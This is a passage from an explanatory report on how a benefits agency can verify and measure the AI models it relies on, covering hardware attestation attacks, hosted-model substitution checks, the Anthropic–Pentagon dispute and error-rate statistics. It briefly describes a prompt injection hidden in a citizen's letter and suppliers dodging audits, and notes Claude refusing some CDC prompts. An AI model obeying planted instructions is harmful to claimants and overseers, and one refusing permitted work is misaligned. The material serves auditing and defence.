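The upper figure for WireTap comes from Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025), which gives a range of $50 to $1,000 for WireTap and Battering RAM together. The physical part of TEE.fail takes about three minutes, according to *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025).

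The chip makers' replies are consistent with their earlier documents, which had excluded physical attacks. Intel (2025) does not plan to list WireTap or Battering RAM in the public catalogue of security vulnerabilities, and advises customers to understand the physical protection of the machines they rely on. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) cites the same exclusion for TEE.fail. But many customers use this technology because they don't want to trust the operator, which has the machines in its building. Asad and colleagues acknowledge that customers have to trust the cloud company to guard the hardware even though they distrust it as the manager of the software.

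If the agency's checking server accepts reports from any genuine Intel processor, an attacker can buy a server, extract its key at home and use it to impersonate the agency's cloud, even if the agency's own machines are in a guarded building. Chuang and colleagues therefore suggest accepting reports only from individual chips known to be in secure locations. *TEE Anchor* likewise proposes that organisations vouch for their own machines. The agency should also reject reports from Milan chips, whatever firmware version is listed.

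Accreditation is therefore useful alongside attestation. Assessors can inspect the locks, staff checks and inventory of machines, and the agency can put the chips from that inventory on its approved list. Together, these measures would not stop a cloud company determined to cheat with its own hardware, but they would greatly reduce the number of people who could cheat.

### What if someone breaks the signatures?

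Attestation also depends on cryptography. AMD's chips sign their reports with ECDSA P-384, an elliptic-curve signature method. Anyone who could forge these signatures could fake a report without touching a chip. A poor choice of cryptography has already caused one failure. In February 2025, Google disclosed that AMD processors used an insecure hash to check updates to their microcode, the processor's low-level instructions. The flaw could let an attacker load malicious microcode underneath a protected virtual machine.

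A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break elliptic-curve signatures and RSA, another widely used method. Governments have therefore been moving to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand such computers. They gained another reason to hurry on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards published by NIST.

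The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) points out that NIST's statement two days earlier did not name any either. An agency therefore can't tell from the public statements whether the signatures on its attestation reports are affected.

On 2 December, the US signals intelligence agency, NSA, and two other federal cybersecurity offices said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", but urged industry and government to upgrade quickly. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that NSA also told operators of the most sensitive US networks to remove several unapproved methods, including some widely used to sign software. P-384 is presumably not one of them, since NSA has long approved it for such networks. Britain's NCSC advised organisations with sensitive data or critical systems to speed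 up, and most others to take a measured approach.

New purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026). Reports differ on the deadline for other federal systems. Otto gives 2030 for the whole transition. Matishak and Martin give 2035, with earlier deadlines for the most important systems: 2030 for exchanging encryption keys and 2031 for digital signatures.

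An agency or supplier can easily change the signature on a model file by signing the file again with a new method. NIST's standards include ML-DSA, which relies on mathematical structures called lattices, and SLH-DSA, which relies only on hash functions. On 30 November, Anthropic published results that slightly lowered its long-term confidence in the mathematics behind ML-DSA, though they do not break it in practice. SLH-DSA signatures are large, at roughly 8 to 50 kilobytes, but still tiny compared with a language model of many gigabytes. A cautious supplier could sign each model with both methods.

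Attestation is harder to change because the chip maker decides how the chip signs. An agency may have to wait for new firmware or buy new processors. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight technology companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, supported the faster move. Intel, AMD and Nvidia were not among them. Because an agency may keep its servers for years, one buying them in 2027 should ask the chip maker when attestation reports will have post-quantum signatures.

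If someone learns in 2032 how to forge the type of signature an agency uses, a signed report dated 2027 will no longer be convincing evidence in an appeal, because anyone could have made it later. The agency can guard against this by publishing hashes of its reports in a dated public log now. Known quantum attacks weaken hashes much less than they weaken elliptic-curve signatures.

### What a faithful copy can still get wrong

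Attestation shows which software is running, but not whether that software is safe or accurate. Asad and colleagues give the example of a virtual machine that contains a backdoor. The hardware would report its measurement correctly and give no warning. A fraud classifier with a high false positive rate would also pass attestation.

Decisions also depend on settings outside the weights. If an official lowers the fraud classifier's threshold from 0.8 to 0.7, more people face a fraud check, although the weights and their hash stay the same. Similarly, a language model's output depends on the standing instructions it receives before each letter. The agency should include these settings in the measured software, so that changing them changes M3. This is harder with a collection of benefit rules that staff update every week, so the agency may have to record which version the model used for each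 letter.

A correct model can also receive bad input. If HMRC's false emigration records had gone into a sound classifier, it could still have flagged families who had never left the country. Language models have a further weakness, prompt injection, in which they follow instructions contained in text they were only meant to read. A citizen could hide a sentence in a letter telling the drafting model to confirm that the writer qualifies for a payment. If the model did so, the attestation report would still be correct, because the approved software would have produced the reply.

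## What can an agency check when the supplier runs the model?

Unless the supplier offers remote attestation, the benefits agency can identify the drafting model only by the name the supplier gives it. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) points out that nothing in an exchange with a hosted model proves that the named model wrote the answer, and that a provider can serve a cheaper model and keep the savings.

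*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Seven of them published figures from safety tests, but none gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model they were using was the one tested.

### How a hosted model can change

The simplest change a supplier can make is to release a new version of a model under the old name. The Chinese company DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat for nineteen months while the model it referred to went through ten documented releases. An agency should ask for a name that always refers to the same version, but Abraham and Bucknall found that only five of the nine companies they examined documented such names.

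A supplier can also compress a model without changing its version. Quantisation stores each weight less precisely, for instance in 4 bits instead of 16, which makes the model cheaper to run. The compressed copy may give similar answers, but the agency hasn't measured its error rate. Of seven companies that host other developers' models, only Together AI disclosed the precision it used for each model.

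Other changes do not alter the weights. The supplier may edit the system prompt, the standing instructions it places ahead of the agency's own. If it adds an instruction to keep answers short, the drafting model could leave out appeal deadlines. The supplier may also change the safety filter, a separate program that blocks some requests or answers. Microsoft's Azure cloud, for example, applies a filter by default that OpenAI does not apply when it serves the same models itself.

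*Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) notes that suppliers decide on such changes alone and announce them, if at all, in documentation they can edit at any time. Sometimes the supplier doesn't know about a change, so it can't give the notice that the GSA clause requires. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a bug in Anthropic's service that for weeks stopped the model from choosing its most likely next token. As a result, some answers to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters.

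### Comparing two samples of answers

A language model usually picks each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers, and a single answer is weak evidence of which model produced it. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) therefore collected many answers from a service and many from a trusted copy of the model, then tested statistically whether both sets could have come from the same model.

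The test counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same character. It then compares the average count inside each set with the average count across the two sets:

difference = average match within the trusted set + average match within the service's set − 2 × average match across the sets

Suppose two answers from the same set match at 20 positions on average. If answers from different sets also match at 20, the difference is 20 + 20 − 40 = 0. If they match at only 17, the difference is 20 + 20 − 34 = 6. To check whether a difference of 6 could be due to chance, the tester can pool all the answers, split them randomly into two sets and recalculate the difference, repeating this many times. If the random splits almost never produce a difference that large, the two models probably differ.

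In simulations with 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test caught distortions such as compression a median of 77.4% of the time, with a false alarm rate of 5%. It was weaker when it could compare only characters, which is all that many services return. Even then, it detected every swap between models from different families, but sometimes only about three-quarters of swaps within the same family.

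Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints, each one company's service for one of four Llama models. Meta publishes the models' weights, so the team could run trusted copies for comparison. At 11 of the 31 endpoints, the answers differed from those of the published weights, in some cases as much as answers from two different models would. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The results date from summer 2024. One of the authors co-founded Together AI, which passed every test, though the company learned of the results only on publication.

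A difference is not necessarily an error. The team found only a moderate link between the size of the difference and the gap in accuracy on programming problems, so an agency whose test detects a difference would have to measure the error rate again.

A dishonest supplier could also recognise the test prompts and send only those to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test that is harder to recognise because it uses ordinary questions and sends each one only once. The tester compares each reply with many from the trusted copy, typically 100. But Karvonen and colleagues point out that this test could not reliably detect 8-bit compression, which is milder than 4-bit.

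### Watching one service over time

An agency without a trusted copy of the model can compare the service's current answers with its earlier ones. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), researchers queried 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities that the services reported for a single token. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, about 15% of the total. Of these changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose published weights might lead users to expect stability. Two of the companies, Lambda and Nebius AI, told the researchers they could not share details about the changes.

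This method scored 0.915 in controlled tests, against 0.670 for Model Equality Testing, on a scale where 1 is perfect detection and 0.5 is guessing. The method works only if the service reports probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) removes that requirement by searching for prompts where a tiny change in the model greatly alters the answers. Its test costs about a thirtieth as much as the next best test that uses only text.

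Frequent testing produces false alarms. If the agency tests the drafting model every month at a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is:

1 − 0.95^12 ≈ 0.46

A 1% rate reduces this to about 11%, but the test then misses more real changes.

### Checking the answers themselves

An agency could try to check a particular letter by running the same prompt through a trusted copy of the model, but the copy often produces a different letter even when the supplier used the same model. This happens because computers round numbers differently depending on the order in which they add them. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which one prompt, run 1,000 times with the deliberate randomness switched off, produced 80 different answers.

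They instead feed the finished letter through the trusted copy. At each position the model gives every possible next token a score, the software adds random noise, and the token with the highest total wins. A seed determines the noise. If the supplier and the checker use the same seed, the checker can work out which token should have won:

gap = total for the token that should have won − total for the token the supplier returned

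The gap is zero when the two agree, as they did for more than 98% of tokens. Rounding causes a few small gaps, while a wrong model causes more and larger ones. With false alarms held to 1%, the method scored above 0.999 at detecting 4-bit compression within 300 tokens, about the length of one letter. Subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect, so an agency could detect them in a batch of letters but not reliably in a single letter.

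A second version needs only two tokens to detect 4-bit compression, but the supplier must also send a condensed record of the model's internal calculations. This record shows that the right model processed the text but not that the model wrote it, so Karvonen and colleagues recommend using both versions for critical applications.

| Method | What the checker needs | Reported detection | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
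| Gao and colleagues | Trusted copy or earlier answers | Median of 77.4%, with 5% false alarms | Under $1 per audit |
| *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* | Trusted copy | Unreliable for 8-bit compression | One request per prompt, plus about 100 answers from the copy |
| *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* | Earlier answers with probabilities | 0.915 | One token per request |
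| *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* | Earlier answers | Comparable with methods that use probabilities | A thirtieth of the next best text-only test |
| Karvonen and colleagues, text only | Trusted copy and the seed | Above 0.999 for 4-bit compression within 300 tokens | No extra work for the supplier |
| Karvonen and colleagues, internal record | Trusted copy and the supplier's record | Above 0.999 for 4-bit compression with 2 tokens | Supplier computes and sends extra data |

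### Why closed models are harder to check

The drafting model's developer keeps the weights secret, so the agency has no trusted copy to run. The developer could use Karvonen and colleagues' method on its own servers, but the agency would then have to rely on the developer's report. In principle, a zero-knowledge proof could show that a particular set of secret weights produced a letter. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes 803 seconds to generate the proof for each token from a model with 13 billion weights. At that speed, generating the proof for a 250-token letter would take more than two days.

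The agency can still save a set of answers when it accepts the drafting model and compare later answers with them. This shows whether the service has changed since then, but not which model it was using at the start. If the supplier served a compressed copy from the first day, later answers would still match. A mismatch also doesn't reveal whether the supplier changed the weights, the filter or the system prompt.

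An agency that buys through a reseller can also compare the reseller's answers with those from the developer's own service. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) reports this comparison for three unofficial resellers. The model that one reseller sold as GPT-5 gave answers statistically different from the official model's on two sets of questions. The paper warns that passing the test would not have certified the reseller, since the test covers only the questions asked.

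Contracts can block even these limited checks. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies had terms that restrict benchmarking or could discourage it. The agency therefore needs its own contract to include a right to test.

### Could Anthropic alter or disable Claude?

In 2026, the US government and Anthropic argued in court about how much power a supplier keeps over a model after delivering it. The Department of Defense (which the administration calls the Department of War) was using a government version of Claude, Anthropic's language model, and demanded a contract term allowing all lawful uses. Anthropic refused to permit its use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, and in March the department designated the company a supply chain risk.

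The department relied on a four-page memo in which Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or alter its behaviour during military operations, and that the model could contain hidden biases or backdoors. Anthropic replied in an April filing, reported in Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), that it had no visibility into a deployed model, no technical ability to control it and no "kill switch". It added that the Pentagon could test models before deploying them.

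The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. Its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes unrebutted evidence that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model on the department's systems. To change Claude's behaviour, Anthropic must train a replacement, which cloud providers and the department test before approving. By the time of the ruling, the government had backed away from its claim about backdoor access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic.

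On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the department's exclusion of Claude under a different, broader law, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the opinion. The two judges in the majority answered the "kill switch" point by noting that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version. They wrote that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law covers deliberate subversion and deception, not a contractor's open enforcement of its terms. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case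 Next?*, thought on 20 November that the court would probably do so.

The two rulings are compatible on the technical question. Anthropic could not access the copy in use, but it would determine how the next version behaved. An agency in the department's position can test each new version and keep the old one running until the new one passes.

The agency that rents the drafting model has less protection because it holds no copy. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can intervene in real time, while the government version has only a monitor that cannot affect the model. In 2025 the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic then worked with the government and its partners to make the model suitable for the agency's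 work.

### When the model disappears

A supplier can also withdraw a hosted model, and a government can force it to. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting its Fable and Mythos models or giving any foreign person access to them, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all its customers. The department lifted the controls on 30 June after the company added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Access returned on 1 July.

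Federal agencies had already lost access to Claude once that year, after President Trump told every agency on 27 February to stop using Anthropic's technology. GSA announced that it would immediately suspend all of the company's models on its shared AI platform, and the government's personnel office blocked access the same day.

These were losses of availability, because users had no model. A loss of integrity, in which the wrong model keeps answering, is harder to notice. If the drafting model disappears, staff see an error message and write the letters themselves, but if the supplier replaces it with a compressed copy, the letters keep going out without any error message.

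Protecting availability can damage integrity. If the supplier or the agency sets the system to switch to another model whenever the first one fails to respond, a model that the agency has never tested might write the letters. Insisting on one fixed version risks an outage, because suppliers retire old versions. Abraham and Bucknall report that Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service in April 2026, while Amazon's cloud listed it until September. The agency can prepare for both problems by testing a second supplier's model before it needs one, and by recording which model wrote each letter.

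## What must a published error rate contain?

Once an agency knows which model is running, it can measure how often that model is wrong and publish the result. Suppose the fraud classifier scores 100,000 claims, of which 1% are fraudulent. It catches 90% of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
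| Honest claims | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| All claims | 5,850 | 94,150 | 100,000 |

The false positive rate is 4,950 out of 99,000, or 5%, and the false negative rate is 100 out of 1,000, or 10%. Precision, the share of flagged claims that are fraudulent, is only 900 out of 5,850, or about 15%. Most flagged claims are honest because honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones 99 to 1, so wrongly flagging 5% of the honest claims produces 4,950 flags, while catching 90% of the fraudulent ones produces only 900.

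The contractor could truthfully advertise this classifier as 95% accurate, since it is right about 94,950 of the 100,000 claims. But a program that never flagged any claim would be right about all 99,000 honest ones, and therefore 99% accurate. Agencies are likely to see accuracy figures like these in the declarations that the EU's AI Act will require.

Publishing the four counts in the table avoids most of the confusion. Readers can then calculate whichever rate they need, including the share of flags that are wrong. That share is 85% here, and people easily mistake it for the false positive rate.

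### How far could the rate be off by chance?

An agency never knows the true rates. It estimates them from a sample, and another sample would give slightly different figures. A confidence interval shows how large that uncertainty is. For x errors in n cases, with p = x/n, the Wilson interval is:

( p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. If the agency drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

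Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 20 of 400 honest claims in one test and 2 of 40 in another. The error rate is 5% in both, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3.3% to 7.6% in the first test and from about 1.4% to 16.5% in the second. If an agency published only the 5% figure, readers could not tell how uncertain it was.

NIST's *Confidence intervals*, a page in its statistics handbook, recommends this formula over the more common p ± z √( p(1 − p)/n ), which can produce impossible values, such as a lower limit of −1.8% for 2 errors in 40. For samples smaller than about 20 to 40 cases, Lu (2020), in *Estimating Instrument Performance*, a guide to testing devices such as radiation detectors, recommends exact or Bayesian methods instead. The exact interval for 2 errors in 40 is 0.6% to 16.9%, so the choice between the exact method and the formula NIST recommends matters much less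 than sample size.

A test that finds no errors doesn't show that the error rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is (1 − p)^n. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so after zero errors in n cases, the agency can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n (the "rule of three"). If the agency checks 300 letters from the drafting model and finds no errors, up to 1% of its letters could still be wrong, which would be up to 1,000 a year for an agency that sends 100,000.

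### Small groups

An agency also needs to know whether the classifier treats some groups worse than others. The agency may have tested many claims overall but only 40 from carers, for example. If the classifier wrongly flagged 2 of those 40, the true error rate for carers could be a third of the overall rate or three times as high.

A second problem is that comparing many small groups can produce apparent differences by chance. Suppose the true false positive rate is 5% for everyone, and the agency tests 40 honest claims from each of ten groups. The chance that at least one group shows a rate of 12.5% or more is about 39%. The chance that at least one shows no errors is about 75%. A newspaper could report that the classifier discriminates against the group with the high rate and favours the group with no errors, even though both results were due to chance.

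The remedy is to test more people from the small groups. A planning formula in Lu gives the number of cases needed to estimate a rate p to within a margin d:

n = z² p(1 − p) / d²

To estimate a rate of about 5% to within two percentage points, the agency needs about 460 honest claims from each group. If carers make 2% of claims, a random sample would need about 23,000 claims to include that many from carers, so drawing a separate sample of carers takes much less work. If the agency can't do that, it should publish the wide interval for carers and say that it can't tell whether they fare worse, because leaving them out could hide a serious problem.

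The same difficulty affects the false negative rate, because fraudulent claims are a small group. A random sample of 4,000 claims contains about 40 fraudulent ones. If the classifier misses 4 of those, its false negative rate is 10%, with an interval from 4% to 23%. If it wrongly flags 198 of the 3,960 honest claims in the same sample, its false positive rate is 5%, with a narrower interval from 4.4% to 5.7%.

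### Who chooses the threshold?

The classifier's error rates also depend on the score above which it flags a claim. Suppose the agency tries three thresholds on the same 100,000 claims:

| Threshold | Fraudulent claims caught | Honest claims flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 950 | 9,900 | 9% |
| 0.8 | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
| 0.9 | 700 | 990 | 41% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.8 catches 200 more fraudulent claims and flags 3,960 more honest ones, or about 20 honest claims for each extra fraudulent one caught. Lowering it to 0.7 catches another 50 and flags another 4,950, or 99 for each. Whether either step is worthwhile depends on how much money the agency recovers and how a fraud check affects an honest claimant. That is a policy decision, and the agency should make it openly instead of accepting the contractor's default setting.

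The agency also shouldn't report error rates from the same claims it used to choose the threshold. If it tries twenty thresholds and publishes the best result, that result will be partly luck. *Best Practice* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's guidance on testing language models, calls a similar error one of the most common and consequential. The guidance, from nine countries and the EU, advises testers to adjust a system on one set of cases and report results from another.

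### Do the test cases resemble live ones?

A contractor might test the classifier on 500 fraudulent and 500 honest claims, because a balanced set gives a good estimate of both error rates. The classifier would flag 450 of the fraudulent claims and 25 of the honest ones, so its precision would be about 95%. On live claims, its precision is 15%. Precision depends on how common fraud is, so a published figure should be measured on live claims or recalculated using the live fraud rate.

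The error rates themselves can also change with the test set. If it consists of old claims that investigators chose to examine, even the honest ones looked suspicious to somebody, and the classifier may flag more of them than it would of ordinary honest claims. It may also do unusually well on the fraudulent ones, which were obvious enough for investigators to catch. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* (Boban, 2025), a framework by testers across the British government, tells departments always to test in conditions that reflect real use. For the classifier, the best test is a random sample of recent claims, including those with low scores.

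Such a test is expensive and intrusive, because nearly everyone the agency investigates will be honest. But if the agency investigated only the flagged claims, it would learn nothing about the frauds the classifier missed. Checking a smaller sample of unflagged claims helps only a little. If the agency checks 1,000 of the 94,150 unflagged claims and finds no fraud, the rule of three still gives an upper limit of about 280 missed frauds among all the unflagged claims. Since the classifier caught 900 frauds, its false negative rate could be as high as 24%.

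### What if the labels are wrong?

To count errors, the agency compares the classifier's output with investigators' labels. Investigators also make mistakes, and when fraud is rare, even a low error rate in their labels can badly distort the estimate. Suppose they wrongly mark 1% of honest claims as fraudulent. Among 100,000 claims, that adds 990 honest claims to the 1,000 real frauds. If these mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's scores, it will flag about 950 of the 1,990 claims labelled fraudulent. Its false negative rate will appear to be 52% when it is really 10%.

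However, the mistakes may well be related to the scores, because the classifier learned from investigators' earlier decisions. If it has learned their prejudices so well that it flags all 990 of those honest claims, repeating their errors will make it look better than it is. It will appear to miss only 5% of frauds, and its apparent false positive rate will fall from 5% to 4%.

Errors in the test labels remain a problem even with a larger sample, and a confidence interval doesn't reveal them. The agency can have two investigators judge each test claim without seeing its score or each other's decision, and report how often they disagree. It should also wait for appeals to finish before finalizing the labels.

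### Why the rate goes out of date

Even a correct error rate describes only the period in which the agency measured it. If fraud falls from 1% of claims to 0.5%, the classifier's precision drops from 15% to 8%, although its false positive and false negative rates haven't changed. Those rates can also shift when benefit rules change or fraudsters learn which claims the classifier flags.

A March 2026 NIST report on the difficulties of monitoring deployed AI systems describes a growing need for such monitoring in government and business. Boban suggests measuring how far recent cases differ from the training data, and raising an alert if the model's decisions shift by more than a set amount. Both checks take little extra work because they need no new investigations.

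Monitoring the share of claims flagged can miss a serious failure. Suppose fraudsters adapt and the classifier now catches only 300 of 1,000 frauds, so its false negative rate rises from 10% to 70%. The share of claims it flags falls only from 5.9% to 5.3%, which might not trigger an alert. The agency would detect the failure only by checking newly labelled claims. It should therefore give each published rate an expiry date, and measure again sooner if the model, the threshold or the benefit rules change.

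### Measuring the drafting model

The drafting model's answers vary, so it can get the same letter right one day and wrong the next. The International Network therefore recommends trying each test question several times.

Repeated answers are not as informative as new questions. Suppose the agency sends 100 test letters ten times each, and 50 of the 1,000 replies are wrong. If the model got the same five letters wrong every time, the agency has really learned about 100 letters, and the interval around 5% should be 2.2% to 11.2%. Treating the replies as 1,000 separate cases would give 3.8% to 6.5%, which is far too confident. Statisticians correct for this with an effective number of cases:

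effective number = total replies / ( 1 + (m − 1) r )

Here m is the number of replies to each letter, and r measures how alike those replies are. r is 0 if they are no more alike than replies to different letters, and 1 if the model gets each letter always right or always wrong. With m = 10 and r = 0.5, the 1,000 replies carry about as much information as 182 independent replies. The agency can put this effective number into the Wilson formula, much as *A note on Wilson coverage intervals for proportions estimated from complex samples* does for surveys.

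NIST has begun to address these problems. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a January 2026 draft that offers voluntary advice on testing language models automatically. NIST's *New Report* of February 2026 describes a second publication, which separates how well a model does on the questions in a test from how well it would do on all similar questions. A single score often confuses the two. The estimate for all similar questions has a wider interval because the test could have included different ones. An agency cares about this broader estimate because the letters citizens send will differ from those in the test. When it compares two suppliers' models, one may be clearly better on the test without being clearly better in general.

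NIST also separates differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. A group of models averaged about 83% on two sets of problems, one about reading simple tables and one about judging logical arguments. The models were more consistent on each table problem than on each logic problem, but their success varied more from one table problem to another. If a model's errors were concentrated in certain kinds of letter, an agency could identify those kinds and give them to staff, which it could not do if the errors appeared at random.

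### One correct answer or consistently correct answers?

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) measured how much this inconsistency matters. Their test has 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture with no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with one original and three close variants. The team asked each of 18 models every question six times.

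If a model answers a question correctly in five of six tries, its single-try accuracy is 83%. To measure consistency, Kelly and colleagues calculate the chance that four tries picked at random from the six are all correct. Five of the 15 possible sets of four tries leave out the wrong answer, so the chance is 33%. They then multiply the results for the four questions in a family. A model that got five of six tries right on each of the four questions would score about 1% for that family.

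The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right in 97.8% of single tries and scored 92.4% on this stricter measure. Claude Opus 5.5 was right in 91.2% of single tries but scored 63.0%. An agency cannot calculate one figure from the other, because the stricter score also depends on how errors are distributed. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had been spread randomly across the questions, it would have scored about 70% on the stricter measure, but they were concentrated in a few questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong, and half from questions it sometimes got right.

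Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so these figures are not error rates for everyday work. Misreading images also caused 73% of the wrong answers, while the drafting model mostly reads text, apart from some handwritten letters from citizens. The gap between the two measures is the result that carries over. The agency should publish the single-try rate, because it predicts how many letters will be wrong. It should also publish the share of test situations in which every reply was right, because two widows in the same position should not get different answers.

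The agency must also avoid counting variants of one letter as unrelated tests. It might, for example, make 400 test letters by changing the names and dates in 100 originals. For the twelve best models in Kelly and colleagues' test, r among variants of the same question was between 0.09 and 0.20, so four variants gave about as much information as 2.5 to 3.1 unrelated questions. Variants of benefit letters could be more alike, and four of them would then give less.

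Scores also depend on how testers treat refusals. Kelly and colleagues counted refusals as failures, which gave Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 63.0%. It would have scored 67.4% if they had counted refusals as correct. In strict checks of the test itself, they discarded 115 of 251 families after finding problems such as ambiguous questions, inaccurate reference answers or unfaithful variants. An agency writing its own test letters about complicated benefit rules should expect many to be faulty too.

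### When another model marks the answers

Reading thousands of letters is slow, so agencies will want to have a language model grade them. But the grader makes its own errors, which Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to correct. In their main example, the grader accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of incorrect ones. If 95% of the drafting model's letters are correct, such a grader will accept:

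0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.87

The error rate will therefore appear to be 13% instead of 5%. For a bad model that gets only half its letters right, the grader would accept 60%, so this grader makes good models look worse and bad models look better. To correct the figure, the agency has people label some letters and measures a, the share of correct letters that the grader accepts, and b, the share of incorrect letters that it rejects:

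true share correct = ( share accepted + b − 1 ) / ( a + b − 1 )

In the example, this gives (0.87 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 = 0.95, the right answer. But a and b are estimates, so the number of letters people have labelled limits how precise the result can be. If people labelled 100 correct and 100 incorrect letters, Lee and colleagues' formula for the interval would give an error rate anywhere from zero to about 13%, even if the grader had marked a million letters.

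*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the correction becomes unstable when a + b − 1 is small. This quantity is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. It can also differ between the models being graded. On biology questions, one grader scored 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on another's. If testers use the same correction for both models, they can confidently conclude that the worse one is better. An agency should therefore label a fresh set of letters whenever the supplier replaces the drafting model.

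Kelly and colleagues also used a model as their grader, and had a second model review the answers the grader had marked wrong. The second model flagged 3% of these as possibly right. This review could not find wrong answers that the grader had marked right. Those errors are more dangerous for an agency because nobody would have noticed them before they appeared in, for example, a letter about benefits.

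### The official and the model together

The classifier and an officer together produce the final decision that affects claimants. Suppose officers clear 90% of the honest claims that the classifier flags and uphold 80% of the fraudulent ones. Of 99,000 honest claimants, 495 are wrongly found to have committed fraud, a false positive rate of 0.5% instead of the classifier's 5%. But the officers also clear 180 fraudulent claims and never see the 100 that the classifier missed, so the combined false negative rate is 28% instead of 10%.

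The result is very different if officers tend to trust the classifier. Boban recommends recording the override rate, the share of the system's decisions that staff reverse, and warns that a high rate may mean the model performs badly or staff do not trust it. For this classifier, a low rate would be more worrying, because 85% of its flags are wrong and good officers should reverse most of them. If officers reverse only 10% of flags, they uphold at least 4,365 wrong ones. Their decisions may then become labels for the next version of the classifier, which would be trained to treat those flags as correct.

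The drafting model's errors combine with staff errors in a similar way. If 5% of drafts are wrong and staff catch four in five of these, 1% of letters will go out with the model's mistakes. If staff also introduce an error into 1% of the correct drafts, the total is about 2%. This calculation assumes that staff catch every kind of mistake equally well. Kelly and colleagues found that people and models have trouble with different tasks, which suggests that staff could catch some errors easily. But they may miss mistakes that involve unfamiliar rules.

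The agency can measure the combined rate by mixing cases with known answers into officers' normal work, and it should publish this rate alongside the model's own. The combined rate measures how many people receive a wrong decision, while the model's rate measures how many honest people go through a fraud check before an officer clears them. Repeating the measurement is worthwhile because, as Boban warns, staff who rely on automation can lose the skills they need to check it.

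### What a usable statement looks like

For the fraud classifier, a complete statement fits in a short table. The figures are invented, and the brackets contain 95% intervals.

| What the statement must contain | Fraud classifier |
|---|---|
| Model and settings | Version 3, with its hash; flags scores above 0.8 |
| Meaning of an error | Flagging an honest claim or missing a fraudulent one |
| Test cases | Random sample of 4,000 claims from June 2026, none of them used for training or for choosing the threshold |
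| Source of the labels | Two investigators who did not see the scores; they disagreed on 12 claims, which a third decided |
| Fraud in the sample | 40 of 4,000 claims: 1% (0.7% to 1.4%) |
| False positive rate | 198 of 3,960 honest claims: 5% (4.4% to 5.7%) |
| False negative rate | 4 of 40 fraudulent claims: 10% (4% to 23%) |
| Precision | 36 of 234 flagged claims: 15% (11% to 21%) |
| Groups | Carers: 2 of 40 honest claims wrongly flagged, 5% (1.4% to 16.5%); too few to tell whether carers fare worse |
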